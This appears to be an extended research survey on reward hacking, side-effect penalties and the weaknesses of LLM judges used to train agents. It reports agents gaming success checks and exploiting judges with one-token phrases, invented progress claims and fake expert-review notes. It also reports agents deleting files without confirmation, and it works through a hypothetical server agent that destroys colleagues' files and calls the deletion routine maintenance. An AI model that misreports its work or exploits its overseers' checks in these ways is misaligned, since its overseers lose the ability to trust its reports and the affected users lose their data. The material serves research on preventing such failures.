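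Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also argues, in more general terms, that a small policy change can concentrate on an exploit already close to the starting behavior, so distance alone does not measure the danger. In Wahi's example, an automated process rewrote a model's instructions in a production system. One rewrite adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the model became no more precise at finding defects. An agent that learns to describe its deletions favorably would also be changing only some wording, and it may not have to move far from its starting policy.

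### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in trained models. Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored its responses with the large one.

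The setup closely resembles distilling a critic, with the large model as the critic and the small one as the distilled penalty. The results are therefore fairly direct evidence about distillation errors, though the models judged answers rather than side effects. The experiment has no equivalent of true harm, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people want would be another source of overoptimization.

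They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n responses and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the large model's score followed these curves:

best-of-n: G(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: G(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the small model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve, fitted to values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

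Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α / (2β), with a gain of α² / (4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β · ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β · d. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

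Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed nearly the same under reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 but raises the gain only to 1.79. A better penalty model can therefore be optimized a good deal further, but each further step brings less improvement.

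Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a developer can't carry a limit over from one method to the other. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that a more capable agent may not need a tighter limit, though the comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

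The curves can also be used to estimate how much retraining the reward model would help. If the developer splits the distance d into k equal legs, retrains the reward model before each, and finds the same α and β every time, each leg contributes (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)). The total is the original gain plus β · d · ln k, so retraining four times would add twice as much as retraining twice. The assumption that α and β stay constant is untested, and the formula can't hold for very short legs.

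### What later work found

The reinforcement learning curve also fits other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and measures quality by GPT-4's comparisons. The same curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic one. The study also tried correcting for response length, which such training tends to exaggerate. The correction changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Similarly, the retrained counseling model of Baldo and colleagues lost its known bad habits but acquired others.

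How the limit should depend on the amount of training data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a bound. In their model, responses have normally distributed values with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K. The expected gain is then at most

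σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The second term has an intuitive explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nobody can knowingly do better than the best of the responses they have information about. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of ln m.

Once K equals the logarithm, more optimization adds risk without raising the bound, so Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow with the logarithm of M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the bound by about 37 percent if every response suited every prompt. They tested the dependence on M by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. When the labels had no noise, a curve in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the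 best achievable gain, though a curve in ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiments selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and nobody has yet tested the rule on a policy in training.

For a distilled penalty, M would be the number of runs the critic has labeled. Labeling more runs would then justify only a slightly looser limit, and it would not help with harms that the critic itself misjudges.

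### When a KL limit gives no protection

The KL divergence measures how much probabilities change and doesn't account for the size of the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can make a KL limit useless. It treats the measured reward as the true value plus an error and considers how often the error is very large. The chance of an extreme value falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

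Suppose an erroneous score above 1,000 occurs in one run in a million. A policy that raises the rate to one in a hundred adds about 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of 0.08 from the starting policy. Under a light tail where the chance of such a score is exp(−1,000), the same increase would require a KL divergence of 9.9. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy tail, the average score can grow without bound while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Such a policy has hardly changed, so its true value is no better than the starting policy's. With light tails, and errors independent of the true value, they prove that the true value also grows without bound as the limit on KL divergence is loosened.

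In tests of two open reward models, scores looked light-tailed for text written by a language model. A direct search also looked for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the best input found in 1 percent of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is too little to make the exploit worthwhile. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible inputs.

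The penalty on the server can't have a heavy-tailed error, because P lies between 0 and 1 and no single mistake can earn the agent more than λ. But mild and severe damage may both score close to the maximum, as with strict human approval, so the agent has no reason to prefer the milder kind. Kwa and colleagues raise the same problem with a trading agent, which would ignore the size of large gains and losses if its developers compressed profits into a fixed range.

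The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and true value are related. In their example, a scorer makes errors only on mediocre responses. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, but heavy optimization still selects mediocre responses, because the highest scores all go to those it happened to overrate.

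Side effects seem likely to break the assumption too. Deleting other people's files frees the most space on the server, so the agent gains much more from an error in the penalty on a harmful run than on a careful one.

### What early stopping costs

Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning runs with different KL penalties. The large model's score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made that score settle sooner, much as stopping training early would. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds generally, a KL penalty gives a developer little benefit beyond what stopping training at the right time would provide.

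To decide when to stop, a developer needs a measure that the agent isn't training against, such as the full critic's verdicts on a sample of recent runs or, to catch the critic's own errors, an audit by the owners of the files. With a small sample, the developer could easily miss the point where harm starts to rise. In the earlier table of η values, harm rises from 4.2 to 7.7 percent as η drops from 0.2 to 0.1. With 400 audited runs at each setting, that difference would be only about two standard errors.

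Stopping training at the best possible time still sacrifices some performance. At its peak, the Gemini policy that Kenton and colleagues trained without an opponent was 4.7 percentage points less accurate than one rewarded for correct answers.

### Limits suited to imperfect rewards

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask how strong the limit should be when the reward is known to be imperfect. They assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation r in the situations the starting policy encounters. They then prove a lower bound on the true improvement, which leads to this objective:

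measured reward − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²

σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward under the starting policy, and χ² is another measure of how far the new policy has moved. √(1 − r²) is 0.87 when the correlation r is 0.5 and 0.14 when r is 0.99, so a more trustworthy reward needs a weaker limit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, interprets the weight the same way.

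The χ² divergence penalizes large increases in rare behavior much more than the KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of a behavior from one in a million to one in a hundred gave a KL divergence of only 0.08. The same change has a √χ² of 10, so the exploit would no longer count as a negligible change in behavior.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each policy ends up in each situation, whereas a KL penalty usually compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation. They do this because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the measured reward counted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy's actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

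Several of their measured rewards leave out harm to somebody, so they are closer to side effects than most of the evidence from language models. In the traffic simulation, the measured reward was average speed, and the unrestricted policy raised it by having self-driving cars block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

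| Environment | Starting policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

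Without a limit, every policy ended up worse than where it started. With the χ² limit, all four improved, but the limit held some back much more than others. The policies achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation, where the best policy apparently differs greatly from the starting one. These figures are favorable because Laidlaw and colleagues report the limit strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose that strength would have little need for the penalty.

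On the server, the developer would have to estimate r by asking the files' owners to judge a sample of the starting policy's runs. The bound also holds only if the agent never does anything the starting policy would not do.

### Filtering experience before the agent learns from it

The pandemic result reflects a weakness of all limits on distance, which hold back good changes along with bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) lets the agent move any distance but controls which experiences it learns from. When a step earns a reward that the agent's own reward model did not predict, the paper's method, MCVL, makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a while with the new step in its data and the other trains without it. MCVL then scores both policies with the agent's current estimate of reward and discards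 the step if the policy trained with it scores lower.

Suppose an agent has learned that moving a box upward is good, then happens to find a button that gives a large bonus for moving it down. A copy of the agent that trains on the bonus learns to press the button. The current reward model does not include the bonus, so this copy scores badly and MCVL discards the experience.

In four grid-based games and three simulated robot tasks, agents with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the flaw. However, training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. The method also needs initial data free of exploitation. For the grid games, this data came from versions where the exploit was impossible.

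They also asked whether a limit on distance could have worked, by checking whether any strength of that limit would rank the best policy above both the cautious starting policy and the exploiting one. In one game, no strength did so in any of ten runs. In another, some strength did in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending mainly on the rule that turned each agent's estimates of future reward into a choice of actions. They compared only finished policies and did not train any agents under such a limit.

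When Opryshko and colleagues kept the rejected steps and gave them a large negative reward, the agent did worse than when they discarded those steps. As the punished steps accumulated in the training data, the copies learned to avoid the exploit, so their behavior no longer revealed which new steps were dangerous. That reason is specific to MCVL, so the result is only weak evidence that screening works better than penalties in general.

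MCVL depends on the agent having learned the right values before it encounters the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues note that it would not stop an agent whose reward model already rewards the wrong thing. On the server, a reward model trained on careful cleanups may have learned that freeing more space is better. A high-scoring deletion would then not count as surprising, and the agent would learn from it without any check. Training two copies to vet each surprising step would also take far more compute for a large language model than for the small networks in these experiments.

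### Errors in the task reward

All of these remedies assume that the developer knows which part of the reward is weak. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports an exploit that came from combining two rewards. The agent played NetHack, as in ONI. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model, compared pairs of the game's text messages, and a smaller model learned to predict which message Llama 2 preferred. The agent trained on a weighted sum of the smaller model's output and the task reward.

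An agent trained only on the distilled reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and it survived longer. In the hardest task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle more than five levels down in the dungeon. With both rewards combined, it succeeded in about 30 percent of games, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another creature looked like the oracle, which the game's check accepted as success.

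Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". An agent trained only on the task reward never found the trick, and the distilled reward didn't encourage it. The distilled reward made the agent good enough at surviving to exploit a flaw already in the task's success check. When the researchers gave Llama 2 a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle.

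A side-effect penalty is one of two terms in the agent's reward, so testing it alone may not reveal how the agent will behave under both. A tighter limit on the whole policy might have kept the NetHack agent from learning to succeed by hallucinating, but it would also have limited the survival skills that made the agent useful. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still did well, but it succeeded less often.

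## The case for checks that do not depend on the critic's judgment

Whether the NetHack agent was hallucinating is a fact about the game, so no language model had to judge it. People who favor independent checks think developers should measure harms or forbid them outright wherever they can. A program that counts the files on a disk, for example, will get the same number however favorably an agent describes a deletion. Developers would then use the critic only for harms that nobody can specify in advance.

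### Penalizing measured change

An action with a large impact tends to make many goals easier or harder to achieve, including goals that have nothing to do with the task. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, names this as the insight behind attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*. In its simplest form, the agent's reward is

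R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / N) · Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Here s is the current situation, such as the contents of the disk, a is the action the agent is considering, and R is the task reward. The designer supplies N auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a, and Q_i(s, ∅) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is λ times the average difference between the two.

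Suppose the designer of the server agent picks four auxiliary goals, each with a score from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Clear own cache | Delete marked junk | Delete measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the agent's last job | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Save a new 10-gigabyte file | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Print a colleague's junk folder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
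| Plot a colleague's measurements | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Average change** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Clearing the cache incurs a small penalty because programs can rebuild it. The freed space also adds little to the penalty, since an agent that did nothing could still make room one step later. Deleting the measurements incurs five times the penalty of clearing the cache.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that is about to be shut down could do more for almost any goal by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. They compare each action with doing nothing at that step to avoid problems with two other baselines. Comparing with the starting state would penalize the agent for files that other people saved in the meantime, and comparing with a world where the agent had never acted could reward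 it for undoing its own work. In their example, a robot rescues a vase from disposal, collects the reward and then disposes of the vase anyway. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested several related penalties and found that none of them created this incentive with the step-by-step comparison.

The step-by-step comparison has its own weakness, in that it can penalize delayed harm too lightly. In one test, an agent could disable its off switch during the first two steps. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately incurred a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given a penalty of about 250. On the server, scheduling a deletion for tonight would presumably incur a similarly small penalty, because an agent that needed the measurements could still cancel the job.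 A model that predicts several steps ahead can fix this, if the developer has one.

A more basic objection is that AUP doesn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. In the table, deleting junk that its owner wants gone receives exactly the same penalty as deleting the measurements. The designer could drop the junk folder from the auxiliary goals, but somebody would then have to decide which files matter, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary. *Conservative Agency* replies that the penalty protects the designer's chance to correct mistakes. If the agent leaves the junk alone, the designer can tell it to delete the junk tomorrow, but nobody can restore the measurements once they are deleted.

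### Results in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game where an agent moves among cells that live and die by fixed rules. The task reward depended on building or removing certain patterns, not on green cells. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The AUP penalty was not defined in terms of green cells either. It used one auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from frames that the agent collected while moving at random.

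| Task | Side effects compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

This evidence is unusually direct because the agents trained against a side-effect penalty and the researchers measured the side effects separately. However, the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used in training, and the penalty did not come from a critic.

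The study also tested a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state. On the removal task, where little else changes, this penalty prevented more side effects than AUP did. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent usually earned no reward. A server that twenty people are using is more like the second case, because its state also keeps changing.

AUP was sensitive to its settings. When Turner and colleagues raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 on the easiest task, the side-effect score fell from 2.19 to 0.99, but the reward fell from 30.9 to 12.1. At a λ of 5, the agent stopped moving. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one also left the agent with almost no reward. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write that AUP has no principled way to set λ, requires computing Q-values for every auxiliary goal, and does not guarantee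 any limit on the rate of harm.

### A rule that the language model writes once

A language model can also write its knowledge of harm into a program before training starts. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this with PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. They tell a language model what each sensor reading means and describe the safety rule in words. The model then writes a short Python function that returns 1 for an unsafe situation and 0 for a safe one.

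The researchers test the function on up to 100 known violations, and it must flag all of them. It must also flag between 10 and 30 percent of safe situations, because the researchers want it to catch near misses. If it fails either test, the result goes back to the language model, which tries again.

In one task, a robot pushes a box past hazards and pillars and must stay at least 30 centimeters from any hazard. The first function used the required 30 centimeters for hazards and 45 for pillars, and flagged only 2 percent of safe situations. The second used 60 and 75 and flagged 40 percent. The third used 45 and 60. Anyone who reads Python can see these numbers and dispute them, but can learn very little from the weights of a distilled penalty.

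The agent learned from recordings of safe behavior. A learned simulator predicted where its moves might lead, the function labeled the outcomes, and the agent learned to avoid situations that tended to end in a violation. Across 17 simulated robot tasks, an existing algorithm was safe on none by itself and on 15 with PROCO. But its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and "safe" allowed some violations as long as their total was low. Safety got worse when Xue and colleagues skipped the check against data, so a language model's first attempt at a rule may not be good enough.

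On the server, such a function could compare listings of the disk from before and after a run. It might return 1 if someone else's file had disappeared and its owner had not marked it as junk. The twenty users could read this rule before training and object to it. One of them might notice that it misses files the agent has corrupted but not deleted. If nobody notices, the agent can learn to exploit that gap, just as it can learn to exploit a critic's consistent error.

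A written function also depends on its inputs. One of the robots had a speed limit, but its sensors gave only the speed at the end of each step, so a function could miss a violation partway through. A function with a 5 percent safety margin caught 98 of 100 known violations, and one with a 10 percent margin caught 99.

### Rules that no reward can buy off

A weighted penalty puts a price on harm, and an agent that gains enough from the task will pay it. A constraint sets a limit instead. In the formulation that *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses, the policy earns as much reward as it can while costs stay within a bound:

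maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ ξ

E[R] and E[C] are the average reward and average cost of a run, and ξ is the limit on average cost. Xue and colleagues set this limit to zero, so an agent may not delete a colleague's folder no matter how much disk space that would free. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a slack that reverses this priority by protecting the task reward first.

A constraint still relies on an accurate measure of cost. If C comes from the distilled penalty, a deletion that the penalty scores as harmless also satisfies the constraint. Many algorithms also enforce the limit by adjusting λ during training, so at each update the agent still faces a weighted penalty. The firmest rules therefore operate outside the reward. For example, an operating system can block the agent from deleting files it doesn't own.

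Telling the agent about a safety rule is a poor substitute for an independent check. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) found that a coding agent did not reliably follow a safety constraint it had understood. A stronger model didn't help, and the least safe setting in one comparison used GPT-6 Astra.

Training on the rule helps more, but the agent may not follow it with new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office where each tool has a label for its effect. "Destructive" covers anything the agent can't take back, including sending an email, because the recipients will have read it. A program replays the agent's calls and checks, without a judge model, that the user confirmed every destructive one. It found that before training, the model had deleted something or sent a message without confirmation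 94 times. The model learned to ask first with familiar tools, but did so much less often with unfamiliar ones. A guard that blocks unconfirmed destructive calls while the agent is running would avoid that problem, if somebody labels the new tools correctly.

Permissions can also fail to prevent harm that an agent causes by editing its own files. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), agents worked in shared code repositories. Each agent could edit its own files but had to ask a reviewer for any other change. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents did favors for one another by editing their own files, which their permissions allowed. On tasks that contained a trap, 43.7 percent of the completed favors harmed an absent team, although a safe way to help always existed.

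A stricter rule would let each agent edit only what its own task requires. That would prevent these favors, including the harmless ones. Choudhury and colleagues also describe a compromise that permits outside edits once a check shows they are safe for everyone else. They did not test it, and they point out that a system may be unable to identify everyone an edit affects.

### Deterministic checks in working systems

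In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) argues from experience that fixed rules should be able to overrule an AI judge. The observations come from automated rewriting loops, mostly for reviewing legal and commercial documents, like the one that adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary. These loops search for whatever raises the score, although they do not train the model itself.

In a set of 47 contract-analysis cases, agents scored 100 percent after finding stored answers in their workspace. Without those files and the tools to read them, the same system scored 68.1 percent. Runs that used the exploit also scored 100 percent on five other sets, where runs without it scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent. A better judge would probably have passed the copied answers too, because they matched the reference, but removing access to the files eliminated the exploit.

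Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality. The judge agreed with the reference scores in 80 percent of cases on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but in only 51.9 percent on the full set of 54. Four rounds of changes to the scoring instructions did not improve on the original. Only making the judge give its reasons before its score produced a real gain, raising agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. This is some evidence against relying on better instructions to fix a critic, though a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories.

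The revised system runs mechanical checks on every proposed change, and a failed check overrides the AI reviewer's approval. It also measures performance after a change and reverses it if performance falls. In about fifty rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes the reviewer had approved but which made performance worse, and one of these cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

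These observations come from working systems. Wahi reports no controlled comparison of the same loop with and without the checks, the pass rates come from single runs, and the sets contain 9 to 100 cases.

Fixed rules failed in this system as well. In an early version, a rewrite replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the average human score than the judge's own ratings had been. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection rule promoted the broken judge. Wahi accepts that mechanical checks catch only what their developers anticipated. The argument for them is that developers can find such a gap by reading the code, and a single fix applies to every later run. Permitting only a short list of actions also requires less foresight than listing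 prohibitions, but it also blocks some useful work.

### What each check would catch on the server

All of these checks need some access to whatever the agent might harm. AUP needs observations that reflect the state of the measurements, a cost function needs the file listings, and a permission system needs a record of who owns each file. The company can provide all of this because it runs the server, but it would have much more trouble doing so for effects on a customer's machine.

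The entries below are inferences from how each check works, since nobody has compared them on a task like this.

| Harm | AUP | Written cost function | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a colleague's measurements | Penalized if an auxiliary goal depends on them | Caught by comparing file listings | Blocked |
| Scheduling that deletion for tonight | Mostly missed without a longer look ahead | Missed if the second listing comes before tonight | Blocked if the scheduled job has only the agent's permissions |
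| Clearing the agent's own cache while a colleague's program is using it | Penalized only if an auxiliary goal involves that program | Missed by a rule about other people's files | Allowed |
| Persuading a colleague to delete files they still need | Penalized if a goal depends on the files and the agent's model predicts the colleague's response | Caught if the rule covers every missing file, whoever deleted it | Allowed, unless messages need approval |

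A critic could help most with the last two harms, because whether they count as harm depends on what a colleague was doing or had reason to believe. Blocking direct deletion would also mean that the agent gains nothing by describing a deletion favorably, so training would no longer reinforce that description. But the task reward would still favor freeing all 50 gigabytes, so training could reinforce a route the permissions still allow, such as sending a colleague a persuasive message.

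## Which of the critic's weaknesses an agent will exploit

The critic still has to catch harms that permissions can't block, such as the agent talking a colleague into deleting files. Language models used as judges have well-documented biases, and a developer could test a critic for each one before training. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for seven, including preferences for longer answers, positive wording and fabricated citations. But the developer can't tell from a list of weaknesses which to fix first. Over a few hundred training steps, an agent may exploit one of them in nearly every run and never come across the others.

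### How common biases could lower the penalty

A critic with verbosity bias rates longer answers higher, regardless of their content. On the shared server, an agent might delete colleagues' files among two hundred harmless steps, report every step at length, and receive a lower penalty than an agent that did the same damage in five steps. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a version of this bias in which a judge rates an agent's longer record higher even if the extra steps add nothing.

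The direction of length bias depends on the judge. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) had AI judges compare answers with padded versions, the Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama judges favored the padded versions, Claude tended to prefer the shorter answer, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. A developer would therefore have to test the particular critic. The paper's tests compared two answers, whereas a side-effect critic usually judges a single record, so the bias may differ in size.

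When a critic has framing bias, its verdict depends on how the agent describes an event. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion, although the image, question and answer stayed the same. An agent may therefore benefit from this bias without trying to deceive the critic. For example, an agent that deletes three years of measurements during a cleanup might report that it "removed old data to restore free space", which is a natural description but makes the loss sound harmless.

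Self-praise is an agent's claim that its own work is good. For side effects, the equivalent is a claim in its final report that nobody else lost anything. If the critic accepts that claim without checking the log, the agent gets a smaller penalty for deleting other people's files.

Distillation could make any of these biases worse. If most runs with such a statement really are harmless, the small penalty model may learn to base its penalty on the statement and ignore the commands, even if the full critic uses both.

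### Judges that read agents' records

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much an agent's recorded reasoning affects a judge. It took 800 runs by agents doing tasks on websites and rewrote the reasoning without changing the actions or screenshots. Nine models then judged whether each agent had completed its task. A judge accepting a failed run corresponds to a critic missing a harm.

Invented claims of progress had the largest effect, raising the rate of wrongly accepted runs by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A more confident style, with no new claims, raised it by 5 to 10 points. Judges that were similarly accurate on the original records differed considerably in how much the rewriting misled them. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18.

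A false claim of expert review can mislead even a judge that can inspect the files itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to run code, query databases and open files. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the run.

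In 67 to 75 percent of the cases where the note led the two Claude judges to a wrong verdict, they investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert, so failure to investigate wasn't their main problem. With longer investigation, the Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often, while the two open-weight judges changed them less often.

Two further results suggest that an agent would have less influence than the 40 percent figure implies. The note had about half the effect when it appeared in the middle of the record, the part an agent writes, instead of in the judge's instructions. The judges were also easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work on four of the five datasets. The exception was a set of software repairs, where many records contained passing tests. In a side-effect critic, the same tendency would lead to more false alarms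 than missed harms.

### From accepted nonsense to exploited nonsense

These studies measured what judges accept, but they didn't train an agent to exploit it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. Their policy was supposed to solve problems, and the judge could compare its responses with the correct answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had learned to write only a phrase announcing a solution, which the judge rewarded.

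They then tested several judges on ten near-empty responses. Large open models accepted one of the phrases 60 to 90 percent of the time, and GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation up to 35 percent of the time. To fix this, they took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labeled them wrong and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. Judges trained on the combined set accepted almost none of the near-empty responses, and the smaller of them still agreed closely with human graders.

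The problem has not entirely gone away in newer models. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a Qwen3.8 model that accepted one such phrase on 1.5 percent of problems and another on 0.4 percent, and rejected everything else they tried. A Qwen3.6 model accepted a lone bracket on 84.7 percent of problems.

However, high acceptance rates don't necessarily lead to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a judge often accepted nonsense in tests, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Researchers made a more accurate judge by training the first one further, and the policy did exploit that judge.

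### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues explain this with a simple product. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N · p · a

N is the number of responses per step, p is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and a is how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

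Suppose the server agent trains on 256 runs per step. For simplicity, a run gets a reward of 1 if it frees the 50 gigabytes and the critic passes it, and 0 otherwise. In 2 percent of runs, the agent deletes colleagues' files and describes this as routine maintenance, and the critic passes half of these runs. In another 0.5 percent, it deletes the files and says that nobody lost anything, and the critic passes 90 percent of these.

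The maintenance description has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 rewarded runs per step, compared with 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.15 for the false assurance. The agent should therefore exploit the maintenance description first, although the critic is better at catching it. A developer who ranked weaknesses by the critic's error rate would have fixed the false assurance instead.

### Thirty-six training runs

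To test this account, Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless response, such as stray symbols, bare claims of correctness and fake system messages. The policy almost never produced these on its own, so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. They varied each pattern's share of the examples between starting policies, using 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent, to separate how often the policy produced a pattern from how often a judge accepted it.

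The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the study's 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In 5 of the 12 runs, that pattern ranked first on neither factor.

In six further runs, the policy learned only two patterns beforehand, and these made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors, and they recorded their predictions before training. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in every run. In two of the runs, the policy produced that pattern less often than the other one, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

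Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Across the 12 main runs, it began at about step 281 / exposure^1.03. For an exposure of 2.56, that gives about step 107, with an uncertainty of almost a factor of two either way.

The results also help explain the earlier experiment with two judges. Using the same starting policies, Lyu and colleagues found that the more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket on 63 percent of problems and the less accurate one on 13 percent. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in one run.

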